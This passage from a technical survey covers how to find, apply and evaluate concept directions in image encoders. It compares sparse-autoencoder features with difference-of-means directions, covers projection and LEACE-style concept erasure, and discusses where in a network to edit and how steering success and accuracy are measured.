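where δ is the ordinary difference of means. The error for a single image may be large, but only the difference between the two groups' average errors matters, and errors that have nothing to do with the concept largely cancel. The two directions come apart only if the SAE systematically misses something that distinguishes the groups.

The results of Zaigrajew and colleagues fit this. On CelebA, taking the difference of means in the code left the average detection AUC unchanged to two decimals for all three encoders. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, where R² is about 0.7, it lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.86 for "land" and from 0.84 to 0.76 for "water". With SigLIP, where R² is about 0.9 on the same photographs, both AUCs stayed at 0.97.

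The median of a feature is zero unless the feature is active in at least half of the images. Few features in a sparse code are active that often, so a difference of medians can discard nearly every feature. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, it gave AUCs of 0.52 and 0.46, no better than guessing.

The direction an SAE gives is just a noisier difference of means unless something separates the relevant features from the rest.

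### Choosing the features

Joseph and colleagues keep every feature whose average activation on images with the concept exceeds its average on other images by more than a threshold τ, which they pick by trying many values on validation images. To find features for words written across a photograph, they compared ImageNet pictures with copies that had text added. They then added any feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already chosen. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total.

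Sparse Activation Steering (SAS), one of the methods in the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, selects features by how often they are active. It keeps features that are active in more than a certain share of the images and discards those that pass this cutoff in both groups, on the assumption that shared features describe the context. It then takes a difference of means over the remaining features. The benchmark searched for the best cutoff between 30% and 100%, so SAS would miss a concept that the SAE splits among many rare features.

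Another option is to train a linear probe on the codes and keep the features with the largest weights. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, ranked features this way, deleted the top ones for a class, and measured the drop in the probe's accuracy on that class. A probe accounts for overlap between features, so it may give little weight to a feature that duplicates another. The concept can then survive in the duplicate after the top features are deleted.

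Stylist compares the whole distribution of each feature's values in the two groups. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's values would have to move to match the other's. Suppose a feature responds with 0 to every image without the concept, 1 to half of the images with it and −1 to the other half. The Wasserstein distance is then 1, even though both groups have an average of zero.

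All of these methods need images labelled for the concept, but with CLIP, text can replace the labels. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP whose vectors are sparse, so it needs no separate SAE, and selects the features that a concept word activates most strongly in the text encoder. With an ordinary CLIP and an SAE, a researcher can score each image against a sentence such as "a photo of a male" and keep the features whose responses rise and fall with that score. Text can't replace the labels for DINOv2 on its own, because it has no text encoder.

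### Steering with encoder vectors: S&P TopK

Most SAE steering uses decoder vectors, since they are what the decoder adds to a representation. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue for encoder vectors instead. They compare an encoder vector to a CAV, because it too has a high dot product with images that contain the concept and a low one with images that don't. Their method, Selection and Projection TopK (S&P TopK), has three steps:

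- Choose the 16 features that best distinguish the two groups, using Stylist or a linear probe.
- Train a logistic regression to predict the concept from the responses of those 16 features, and use its weights w₁, …, w₁₆ to combine their encoder vectors into one direction, v = Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ.
- Project v out of every representation.

The second step, which they call interpolation, matters because a feature rarely represents gender alone. One feature may respond to "human and male" and another to "human and female". Projecting out both encoder vectors also removes "human", along with details such as hair. If their weights have opposite signs, the shared part cancels, and v points from female to male.

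Bărbălau and colleagues tried to remove gender from CLIP's representations of CelebA faces, using an SAE with 16,384 features trained on about 37 million images. They measured how far the gender balance among the top 500 search results differed from the balance in the whole collection. KL divergence measures the overall difference, and MaxSkew measures it for the most over-represented gender. Lower is better for both. To see what else the steering had damaged, they measured how well hair colour could still be detected in the subgroup where detection was worst. They used Stylist to select the features in every row of the table but the first. "Masked reconstruction" means decoding the selected features and subtracting the result from the original vector.

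| Removal | Interpolation | KL divergence | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Masked reconstruction | – | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| Projection, decoder vectors | No | 0.067 | 0.299 | 0.652 |
| Projection, encoder vectors | No | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Projection, decoder vectors | Yes | 0.099 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| Projection, encoder vectors | Yes | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

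Encoder vectors reduced the gender imbalance more than decoder vectors, with or without interpolation. Masked reconstruction left hair colour barely detectable in the worst group. Reconstruction error can't be the reason, because this version of masked reconstruction subtracts only the selected features from the original vector.

Interpolation almost fully restores the worst-group AUC, but it undoes part of the debiasing. With encoder vectors, KL divergence fell by 0.079 without interpolation and by only 0.035 with it, a loss of more than half the improvement. MaxSkew lost a little under half of its improvement. With decoder vectors and interpolation, MaxSkew was higher than with no steering. Interpolation does preserve accuracy, as Bărbălau and colleagues claim, but partly because it removes less.

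They also report that S&P TopK improves on regular SAE steering by a factor of 3.2. That figure compares its KL divergence of 0.079 with 0.260 for masked reconstruction when a linear probe chose the features. In that setup, masked reconstruction did worse than no steering, and its results varied widely between runs. When Stylist chose the features instead, masked reconstruction reached a KL divergence of 0.061, which is better than S&P TopK, but with a large loss of accuracy. Much of the 3.2-fold improvement therefore comes from how the features were chosen.

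The evidence on text matching, which chooses features by their match to a text prompt, is also mixed. Projecting out the encoder vectors of these features raised KL divergence to 0.165. But masked reconstruction with features chosen this way gave a KL divergence of 0.101, a MaxSkew of 0.237 and a worst-group AUC of 0.748. Its MaxSkew is better than that of S&P TopK and its AUC is almost as good, so text matching can work when combined with masked reconstruction.

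The researchers searched FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age, using stereotyped phrases such as "violent person". Projecting out encoder vectors lowered KL divergence from 0.130 to 0.042 with probe-chosen features and to 0.048 with features chosen by Stylist. With probe-chosen features, masked reconstruction lowered it to 0.057 and projecting out decoder vectors lowered it to 0.105. FairFace has no labels for a separate task such as hair colour, so these results don't show what other information the edits removed.

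S&P TopK changes only the image vectors, so it can be combined with methods that change the text query. BendVLM, one such method, had a KL divergence of 0.019 on CelebA alone and 0.010 with S&P TopK, although the reported ranges overlap slightly.

An ordinary CAV, trained directly on the representations, did worse than S&P TopK. It raised KL divergence from 0.114 to 0.146 and left the worst-group AUC unchanged. The logistic regression in S&P TopK computes Σⱼ wⱼ(eⱼ·h), which equals v·h, so v is also the weight vector of a linear probe on h, except that it must be a combination of 16 encoder vectors. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that this restriction keeps the probe from exploiting accidental correlations in the data.

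That explanation is plausible, but the experiment lacks a comparison with the difference of means, the only direction that makes the two groups' averages equal when projected out. Projecting out an encoder vector can also have side effects. In the toy example, it brings the response for "smiling" to exactly zero but more than doubles the response for "mouth open". The authors also note that their interpolation handles only attributes with two values, and that they did not check whether removing one bias strengthens another.

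### Can anyone tell what the features mean?

A common objection to SAEs is that many features have no clear meaning. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of SAE design, encoder and dataset. One model captioned small parts of the images that activated a feature most. A language model then guessed the concept from some of those captions and used its guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Reconstruction R² was at least 0.89 in every combination, but the average score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions fit the features.

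The captions may be part of the problem, since they leave out visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. In a small survey, people did the same task for two features and averaged 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", below the language model's 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The automatic score seems to track human judgement, but it is hard to tell how closely with so few images.

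The SAE may also have no feature for the desired concept. Kulkarni and colleagues used an automatic tool to label each of 65,536 CLIP features with the best-fitting concept from a list. On a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, 96% matched at least one feature. On two longer lists related to ImageNet, only 73% and 55% did, even though the SAE had been trained on ImageNet. These percentages may understate how many concepts can be steered, because a concept that several features share may not be the best label for any of them.

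A clear label is also a poor predictor of whether a feature can steer. In the same study, 19% of the features scored above average on both how well their label fitted and how well they steered the chatbot, compared with the 17% expected if the two scores were unrelated.

Kulkarni and colleagues respond by deleting the features with the lowest combined scores and training a small extra layer for concepts that the user names. On average, this raised the label scores by 32% and the steering scores by 15%. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead automates the labelling, using a multimodal language model to describe the images that activate each feature most.

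A feature doesn't strictly need a verbal label to be used for steering. With labelled images, a researcher can choose features by how they respond to the images, then test what changing them does. But the same images would also give a difference of means without an SAE, so the SAE is only worth using if it adds something else. It might restrict the direction, as in S&P TopK, or reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label.

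### What does training cost?

An SAE works only for the encoder and layer it was trained on, so each new encoder or layer needs its own SAE. Zaigrajew and colleagues estimate that their whole benchmark takes about 5,000 hours on A100 data-centre GPUs, which includes training the classifiers and computing the metrics as well as training the SAEs. By contrast, computing the difference of means took at most 0.14 seconds per concept on Waterbirds once the representations were available.

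Smaller SAEs take much less compute to train. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 for each of three encoders on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. Joseph and colleagues have released theirs, so anyone who uses the same CLIP model can skip the training. Running an SAE also adds little computation, less than 0.1% per image in the method of Chatzoudis and colleagues. One SAE can serve any number of concepts, so training one is easier to justify for someone exploring an encoder than for someone who wants to remove a single concept and already has the labels.

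## How far should a representation be moved, and where in the network?

Once a researcher has a concept direction v, they still have to choose how far to move along it and which of the network's vectors to move. A bad choice of either can spoil the result even if the direction is good.

### Why steering strength is hard to set

Addition, h + αv, needs a value for α. With a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the strength at which a label changes. Suppose an image gets class A, whose score is ahead of class B's by g. If v favours B over A, so that (w_B − w_A)·v is positive, B overtakes A once

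α > g / ((w_B − w_A)·v)

The lead g differs between images, so each image has its own threshold. A strength below nearly all the thresholds changes hardly any labels, and a very large strength gives every image the same label. The useful range lies in between and varies by concept because the denominator depends on v.

Classifiers with a hidden layer are trained only on representations of real images, and this training doesn't control what they do far from those representations. If α is large enough to push h into such a region, the resulting label is weak evidence about the concept.

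Using the same strength α for every method doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the methods produce vectors of different lengths. For example, FastCAV's vector is half as long as the difference of means when the two sets of examples are the same size, so the same α moves a representation half as far. The length of a probe's weight vector depends on the penalty used in training.

Scaling every vector to length 1 solves only part of the problem. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the difference of means, δ = (1, 0.8), has length 1.28. A step of that length along δ reaches the concept average, but the same step along the ideal classifier's weights, (1, 0), overshoots that average in the first coordinate by 28%.

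Tuning α separately for each method is fairer, but it requires choosing what to optimise. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that there is no standard choice when a benchmark has several measures. Reporting each measure at its own best α gives a set of scores that no single α achieves. AxBench, a steering benchmark for language models, combines its measures with a harmonic mean, which favours balanced scores. For example, scores of 0.9 for concept change and 0.5 for preserved accuracy have a harmonic mean of 0.64, while two scores of 0.7 have one of 0.70. The ordinary average is 0.7 in both cases, and someone who mainly wants the concept removed might prefer the first pair. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid this choice by using projection.

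### Projecting to zero or to an average

A corrected version of projection moves the reading v·h to the average for concept-free images instead of to zero. If m is the mean representation of concept-free images and v has length 1, the steered vector is

h − (v·h − v·m)v

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced this formula to stop image classifiers from relying on artifacts in their training data. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes the same edit as addition whose strength, α = v·m − v·h, depends on the image.

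The difference can change an image's label. In the first example, the direction for "smiling" was v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the average unsmiling face is m = (0.5, 0.25, 3), which has a reading of 0.5 along v, and a classifier labels an image "portrait" if h₁ + h₂ is above 0.5.

| Image | Original vector | h₁ + h₂ | Projected to zero | h₁ + h₂ | Projected to the mean | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
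| Smiling face | (2, 1, 3) | 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0.2 | (1.1, −0.2, 3) | 0.9 |
| Average unsmiling face | (0.5, 0.25, 3) | 0.75 | (0.2, −0.15, 3) | 0.05 | (0.5, 0.25, 3) | 0.75 |
| Another unsmiling face | (0.7, 0.6, 2) | 1.3 | (0.16, −0.12, 2) | 0.04 | (0.46, 0.28, 2) | 0.74 |

All three images are initially labelled as portraits. Projecting to zero removes that label from all of them, including the two without a smile, while projecting to the mean preserves it.

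The two steered vectors differ by (v·m)v, which is the same for every image. In a linear classifier, this difference only adds a constant to each class's score. Retraining the classifier on the steered vectors can correct for that constant, but Zaigrajew and colleagues train their classifiers on unsteered representations and then project to zero. Some of the damage they measure may therefore come from this shift and not from a poor direction.

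Projecting to the mean still changes the third face, because its reading was 0.9, not 0.5. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* assumes that concept-free images barely vary along v and that all other concepts lie at right angles to it, and calls this a strong assumption. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that the assumption may fail when the dataset is small or the concepts are entangled. They add that a misleading cue for one class may be a valid cue for another, and a single projection removes it from both. The method in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) uses a function of the input to decide which concepts to project out for each image, so clean images are left unchanged if the function classifies them correctly.

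The same formula gives a natural strength for adding a concept if m is replaced by the average of images that have it. If smiling faces have an average reading of 2, the average unsmiling face needs α = 1.5. However, the result matches the average smiling face only along v.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a reflection, h − 2(v·h)v, which reverses the sign of the reading to switch a concept to its opposite. This makes sense if zero lies midway between the two groups. In the example the midpoint is 1.25, so the reflection would move the smiling face from 2 to −2, far below the unsmiling average of 0.5.

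### Removing a concept more thoroughly

Projecting out a probe's weights often leaves enough of the concept for a new probe to detect. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects out its weights, and repeats both steps on what remains until no new classifier does better than guessing. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

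Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, which they expected, since INLP is designed to remove only information that linear classifiers can use.

INLP can remove much more than the concept. In the two-coordinate example, the first round projects out (1, 0). The second classifier can use only h₂, so the second round projects out (0, 1) and every representation becomes the same point. Projecting out the difference of means takes one round and preserves one coordinate. *LEACE* reports a similar problem in BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP aimed at 18 parts of speech removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than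 by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), each INLP projection also shortens the vectors, which shrink to zero if the rounds continue.

One well-chosen projection may be enough to hide a concept from linear classifiers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection along the difference of means hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

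R-LACE trains a projection against a linear classifier. The projection removes a fixed number of dimensions and is chosen to make the loss of the best linear classifier trained on the result as high as possible. R-LACE finds it by gradient-based training, so the result depends on how well the optimisation works. When *LEACE* compared the methods on removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, R-LACE came close to complete removal with a small edit, but LEACE was about 100 times faster.

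LEACE needs no iterative training because its solution is a formula. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

h − (f·(h − μ))δ, with f = S⁻¹δ / (δ·S⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference of means, μ is the average of all the representations and S is their covariance matrix. The filter f measures how much of the concept an image has, and the formula subtracts that much of the pattern δ. The edit makes the two group means equal, so no linear classifier can use the concept on the data that supplied δ. On new images, the result depends on how well δ was estimated.

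Of all edits of the form Ah + b that equalise the means, LEACE moves the representations least in average squared distance. In the two-coordinate example with balanced groups, that distance is 2.05, compared with 2.19 for projecting out δ around the same overall average. A newly trained linear classifier could extract the same information from either result. The smaller move mainly helps classifiers that were trained before the edit.

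Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain projection along the difference of means is the same as LEACE if the data have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. Otherwise, the difference can be large. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information before every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, a method that ignores both the average and the correlations. Removing random directions had no visible effect. Because this experiment used a language model, it doesn't show how large the gap would be for images.

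Even complete linear removal of gender can leave a classifier with a gender gap. In the biographies, LEACE lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%, and cut the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. One possible reason is that a concept can be undetectable across a whole dataset and still be detectable within one class, such as nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this problem, and in some of their experiments they trained each round's classifier on a single class to address it.

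Zaigrajew and colleagues left all three methods out of their benchmark. They argue that repeated projection could badly damage other concepts, since concept directions often overlap, and that the number of rounds would need tuning for every direction and task. They also found that a single projection was often enough on synthetic data. They left out LEACE because it transforms the representations before projecting, which might distort a comparison of directions found in the original space. They also had only about as many images as dimensions, too few for a good estimate of the covariance matrix that LEACE needs.

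These are good reasons for a benchmark that compares directions, but they don't show how well the best available removal would work on images. The shortage of data may also matter less than it seems. In the formula above, f·δ equals 1 for any invertible matrix used in place of S, so a poor estimate of S still equalises the means and only makes the edit larger than necessary. Estimating S also doesn't require concept labels, so unlabelled images of the same kind could help.

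### The final vector or a middle layer

Zaigrajew and colleagues steer only the final summary vector. The classifier reads this vector directly, so no layer in between can undo the edit. If the edit is made in a middle layer, later layers may compensate for it, which researchers call the Hydra effect, a term from work on language models. For example, if someone removes "watermark" from a vision transformer's CLS token halfway through the network, the patch vectors may still contain it, and the next layer can copy it back.

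Editing every layer blocks this route, but each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. *LEACE* therefore fits the edits in order. It edits the first layer's vectors, runs them through the next layer, and uses the output to compute that layer's edit. Directions computed in advance from the unedited network may fail to remove the concept.

A middle layer may still be the better place to edit if it represents the concept more cleanly. Delzer and Bender note that deeper layers usually separate high-level concepts better, while shallower ones may suit other concepts. They call the choice of layer crucial and warn that it may take extensive tuning. Tuning is also unreliable when the validation set has very few images that break the misleading pattern, such as landbirds on water. If the researcher then retrains the network, the layers before the edit have to stay frozen, or they may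 learn to represent the concept along a different direction.

The layer where probes detect a concept best may not be the layer where changing it has the most effect. When *LEACE* removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, word prediction barely got worse before layer 8 and got worst at layer 11, although probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed so many dimensions that the damage may have had little to do with part of speech.

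### The summary token or the patches

Steering an image's summary vector can't target just one of two dogs in the image. Editing patch vectors gives finer control, but the edit has to affect the vector that the classifier or other downstream model uses. If a classifier uses only the CLS token, changing patch vectors after the last layer has no effect on its output. If it uses the average of 256 patch vectors, adding αv to 20 of them moves the average by only about 0.08αv.

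Steering one object also requires the patches that cover it to contain information about it. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with DINOv2, CLIP and I-JEPA, an encoder that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. They connected each encoder to a language model through a trained linear layer, then read the patch vectors inside the language model with an SAE that had been trained on text and whose features were already labeled.

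The test used 380 photographs from COCO, in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. For each photograph and each layer of the language model, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active SAE features and noted which patch activated each one most. Another language model discarded features whose labels didn't match an object in the picture. The score is the share of the remaining cases in which the patch lay inside the matching object's box.

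| Encoder | With Gemma-2-2B | With Gemma-2-9B | With LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| I-JEPA | 70.2% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 64.2% | 26.1% |

Kravets and colleagues attribute the differences to training, because CLIP's caption matching does little to make a patch vector describe its own patch, while DINOv2's training also covers individual patches. The encoders rank in the same order with all three language models, but CLIP's score more than triples between the two Gemma models. The test therefore measures the encoder together with the connecting layer and the language model, so 20.1% isn't a fixed property of CLIP. The boxes also include some background, so a patch can count as correct without showing the object.

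A low score matters for steering because the patches over a cat may not be the ones that lead the language model to mention a cat. When Kravets and colleagues edited only the object's patches, the descriptions changed as intended much more often with DINOv2 than with CLIP, where the edit often had no effect. Editing all of CLIP's patches could change the description, but it also affected the rest of the scene. One edit meant to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog led the model to describe a person in a blue jacket standing by a fence.

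## How are concept change and classification accuracy measured?

Steering succeeds if the concept changes as intended and a classifier can still predict the other labels from the representation. Researchers measure the two separately, and almost every measure can give a good score to a useless or destructive edit.

### Scoring the direction before steering

Detection AUC measures how well a concept direction v separates images that have the concept from images that don't. It considers every pair made of one image with the concept, h₁, and one without it, h₀:

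AUC = share of pairs in which v·h₁ > v·h₀

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so the length of v has no effect and no threshold is needed. Reversing v, however, turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1, even though both directions are equally good for projection.

The F1 score needs a yes-or-no prediction for each image. Zaigrajew and colleagues choose the threshold on training images, at the reading where the share of concept images detected exceeds the share of false alarms by the most. On test images they then compute

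F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of concept images detected, FN the number missed, and FP the number of false alarms. F1 depends heavily on how common the concept is. Suppose a direction detects 80% of the images with the concept and raises a false alarm on 20% of the others. If half of all images have the concept, F1 is 0.80. If only 5% have it, F1 is 0.29, because false alarms outnumber correct detections by almost five to one. AUC is the same in both cases. The CelebA attributes range from "bald", at 2% of the training images, to "no beard", at 83%, so an average F1 over them partly reflects how rare they are.

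AUC and F1 still tend to rise and fall together. When Zaigrajew and colleagues fitted a line to the two scores, R² was above 0.9 on CelebA and above 0.6 on skin lesions, so reporting both adds little information.

Both measures use unsteered images, so they test how well v detects the concept, not what happens when a representation moves along v. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the classifier's weights and the difference of means detected the concept almost equally well, but only projecting out the difference of means left a new classifier unable to detect it.

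### Changes in a probe's output

A common measure of concept change is how much steering changes the output of a second probe for the same concept. For example, the average probability it assigns to the concept might rise from 0.2 to 0.7. But probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so an increase in a logistic probe's raw score that moves one image from 0.50 to 0.95 moves another only from 0.98 to 0.999. A small average change can therefore mean that the steering was weak or that most images were already near the limit.

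*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), a study of language models, uses such "validation probes" to measure *completeness*, or how fully the target concept changed, and *selectivity*, or how little other concepts changed. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports both, along with a combined reliability score.

For removing a concept with k possible values, the ideal is a probe that gives every value the same probability, 1/k. If D is the distance between the probe's actual prediction and this ideal, completeness is

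1 − D / (1 − 1/k)

For a concept with two values, a probe output of 50% gives a completeness of 1. An output of 90% is 0.4 away from the ideal of 50%, so completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2.

Equal probabilities aren't always the right target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* notes that a classifier with no evidence should fall back on how common each value is. About 4% of CelebA faces have a mustache, so a probe trained on a typical sample of them should give every face a 4% probability of having one once the concept is removed. But its completeness would then be only 0.08. Training the probe on equal numbers of faces with and without mustaches avoids the problem.

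The *flip rate* is the share of images whose predicted label changes with steering. It is easy to understand but depends on the labels before steering, because an image that the judge already assigns to the target concept can't flip toward it. A fairer version is calculated only over images that could flip, and reports each steering direction separately.

### Steering disparity

When the concept lowers a classifier's accuracy, researchers can ask how much of that loss steering repairs. Zaigrajew and colleagues call their measure steering disparity (SD). It needs counterfactual pairs, such as photographs with and without a watermark:

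SD = (A_clean − A_steered) / (A_clean − A_concept)

A_clean is the accuracy on the clean images, A_concept is the accuracy on the same images with the concept added, and A_steered is the accuracy on the images with the concept after steering. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean photographs and 48% of watermarked ones, and steering brings the watermarked ones back to 80%. The watermark lowered accuracy by 42 points, and accuracy after steering is still 10 points below the clean level, so SD is 10/42, or about 0.24.

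| Accuracy after steering | SD | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | −0.10 | Better than on the clean images |
| 90% | 0 | Full recovery |
| 80% | 0.24 | About three-quarters of the loss recovered |
| 48% | 1 | No recovery |
| 40% | 1.19 | Worse than without steering |

A value below 0 isn't necessarily better than 0, because steering may also have removed another source of error or pushed vectors toward the correct class for reasons unrelated to the watermark. For example, if every test image shows a cat, a direction that pushes every vector toward the cat class will get an excellent SD even if the watermark is as easy to detect as before. Checking accuracy on other classes would reveal this.

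SD is also unstable when the concept barely reduces accuracy, because the denominator is then small. The watermarks that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested did not reduce DINOv2's accuracy, which leaves SD undefined. Adding the word "husky" to cat photographs lowered SigLIP's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the test set has only 50 cats, so the loss comes from about eight photographs. Each one changes SD by about 0.12, so two methods can differ by that much because of a single photograph.

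### When a direction judges itself

Adding a concept direction always raises the reading along that direction:

v·(h + αv) = v·h + α|v|²

If v comes from a linear probe's weights, then with a large enough α the same probe will detect the concept in every image. This holds for any such v, including one that a probe learned from randomly assigned labels. Projection has the opposite problem, because the probe that supplied v always fails afterwards, even if the concept is still there.

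*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) shows how this circularity can affect a whole set of results. The study uses VideoMAE, a video encoder with 12 layers, and short computer-generated scenes. Half the scenes are physically possible, and the rest show something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen and reappearing elsewhere. Alam trained a linear probe on the average patch vector at layer 5 to distinguish possible scenes from impossible ones, and it was 70% accurate. Alam then scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1, added a multiple of this vector to every patch, and used the same probe to judge the result.

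The probe gave every test video a probability of being impossible of about 1.0 at a strength of 5 and about 0 at −5. The flip rates were 0.25 and 0.75, respectively, because, as Alam explains, the probe already classified about 75% of the videos as impossible before steering. The difference therefore doesn't show that "possible" is the easier direction. In both directions, every video that could flip did so, which is mathematically guaranteed at a high enough strength.

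Alam also reports *directional purity*, which is the cosine between v and the change in the average vector at layer 5, and *representation drift*, which is the length of that change. To find out where steering works, Alam added the layer-5 direction at each layer in turn, with a strength of 10, and measured the effect at layer 5.

| Layer where v is added | Flip rate | Directional purity | Could the purity have been different? |
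|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | No |
| 6 to 11 | 0 | 0 | No |

Adding 10v at layer 5 changes the average vector there by exactly 10v, so the purity must be 1 and the drift must be 10, whatever v represents. Adding it at layers 6 to 11 must give zeros, because the network computes layer 5 before those layers. A probe at layer 3 would have shown the same drop after layer 3, so the drop after layer 5 does not support Alam's interpretation that the encoder's representation of physics is located in layers 0 to 5.

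The results for layers 0 to 4 show that part of the added vector survives the layers in between, which could have altered or cancelled it. But transformers pass a copy of each vector forward from layer to layer, so part of a random vector would probably survive too, and Alam doesn't report that comparison. A stronger test would be to add v at layer 5 and measure the result at a later layer with a separately trained probe.

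### Finding an independent judge

Researchers should train the classifier used to evaluate the steering on different images from those used to find the direction. To test addition, they should train it on real, unsteered images, because the aim is to produce vectors that look like those of real images with the concept. To test removal, they should train a new probe on the steered vectors, since an old probe may fail only because its own direction is gone.

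Checking steering with a separately trained probe isn't enough if both probes' training images share a confounder. In the data set of 13 polar bears in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, two of the zoos have only females, so a probe for sex can do well by recognising their enclosures. Testing it on a new bear doesn't rule this out if the training set includes other bears from the same zoo. If that probe's direction were used to steer toward "female", a second probe trained on other bears from those zoos might classify the result as female when only the background had changed. Holding out a whole zoo would be a better test, but the set that the study held out this way had only two bears.

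The study's main experiment measures concept change by image retrieval rather than with a probe. The researchers had further trained DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to recognise individual gorillas. They added a direction for sex at a middle layer, ran the remaining layers, and retrieved the five most similar photographs of other gorillas. They counted a flip when the best match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, according to labels from primatologists.

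At a strength of 16, steering flipped 24% of the test photographs, compared with less than 4% for random directions. This control is important because any large enough push changes some matches. The researchers also checked whether the steered vectors still resembled real ones. They measured the distance from each stored photograph's vector to its nearest neighbour, and counted a steered vector as degraded if its distance to the nearest stored vector exceeded the 99th percentile of those distances. Under 1% were degraded at a strength of 16. Stronger steering seemed to work better, but it degraded nearly all the vectors. For age, steering had a substantial effect only when many of the vectors were already degraded.

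Even this judge could share a confounder with the direction. The researchers examined which parts of the pictures the probe used and found that it sometimes identified a female by her nursing infant. Steering toward "female" might therefore partly steer toward "infant". The most similar photographs would then show mothers with infants and would count as successes.

Simulated data lets researchers compare a steered representation with the correct one. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) generated artificial representations from a concept and a second factor that stands for everything else, so they could calculate exactly what each representation should become when only the concept changes. Their method trains one network to remove the concept and another to rebuild the representation with a chosen value of the concept. Steering became slightly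 less accurate when they made the concept and the second factor slightly dependent on each other. Even a separately trained probe for the concept could miss such errors, because it measures whether the new concept is present, not whether the rest of the representation is right.

### Accuracy overall and in the worst group

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. Accuracy after steering depends on whether the classifier was trained on unsteered or steered vectors. Using a classifier trained on unsteered vectors shows how adding steering would affect a finished system. Retraining the classifier on steered vectors lets it adjust to the edit, so its accuracy shows whether the vectors still contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. Zaigrajew and colleagues mostly use a classifier trained on unsteered vectors. They retrain it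 for a set of photos of animals in typical and unusual surroundings, where they project the background directions out of the training data as well.

Zero-shot top-1 accuracy uses text vectors as the classifier, so it measures how often the steered image vectors still match the right class descriptions. It can fall even if a retrained classifier would do as well as before. Comparisons between methods should therefore not mix zero-shot accuracy with ordinary accuracy.

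Overall accuracy can hide failures in small groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of Acc(g)

In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The accuracies below are invented, but the numbers of images are real.

| Group | Test images | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,255 | 98% | 95% |
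| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | 90% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 642 | 95% | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 60% | 75% |
| All test images | 5,794 | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Steering raises worst-group accuracy by 15 points but overall accuracy by only half a point. If the groups had the same shares as in the training set, where 73% of the images show landbirds on land, steering would lower overall accuracy from 96.6% to 94.6% and so would look harmful.

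The worst group is often small, which makes its accuracy uncertain. With 642 images and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2 points. The validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so the standard error there is about 4 points, too large for the set to be a good guide for tuning. Worst-group accuracy also requires someone to define the groups beforehand, and it can't reveal a problem in a group that nobody labelled.

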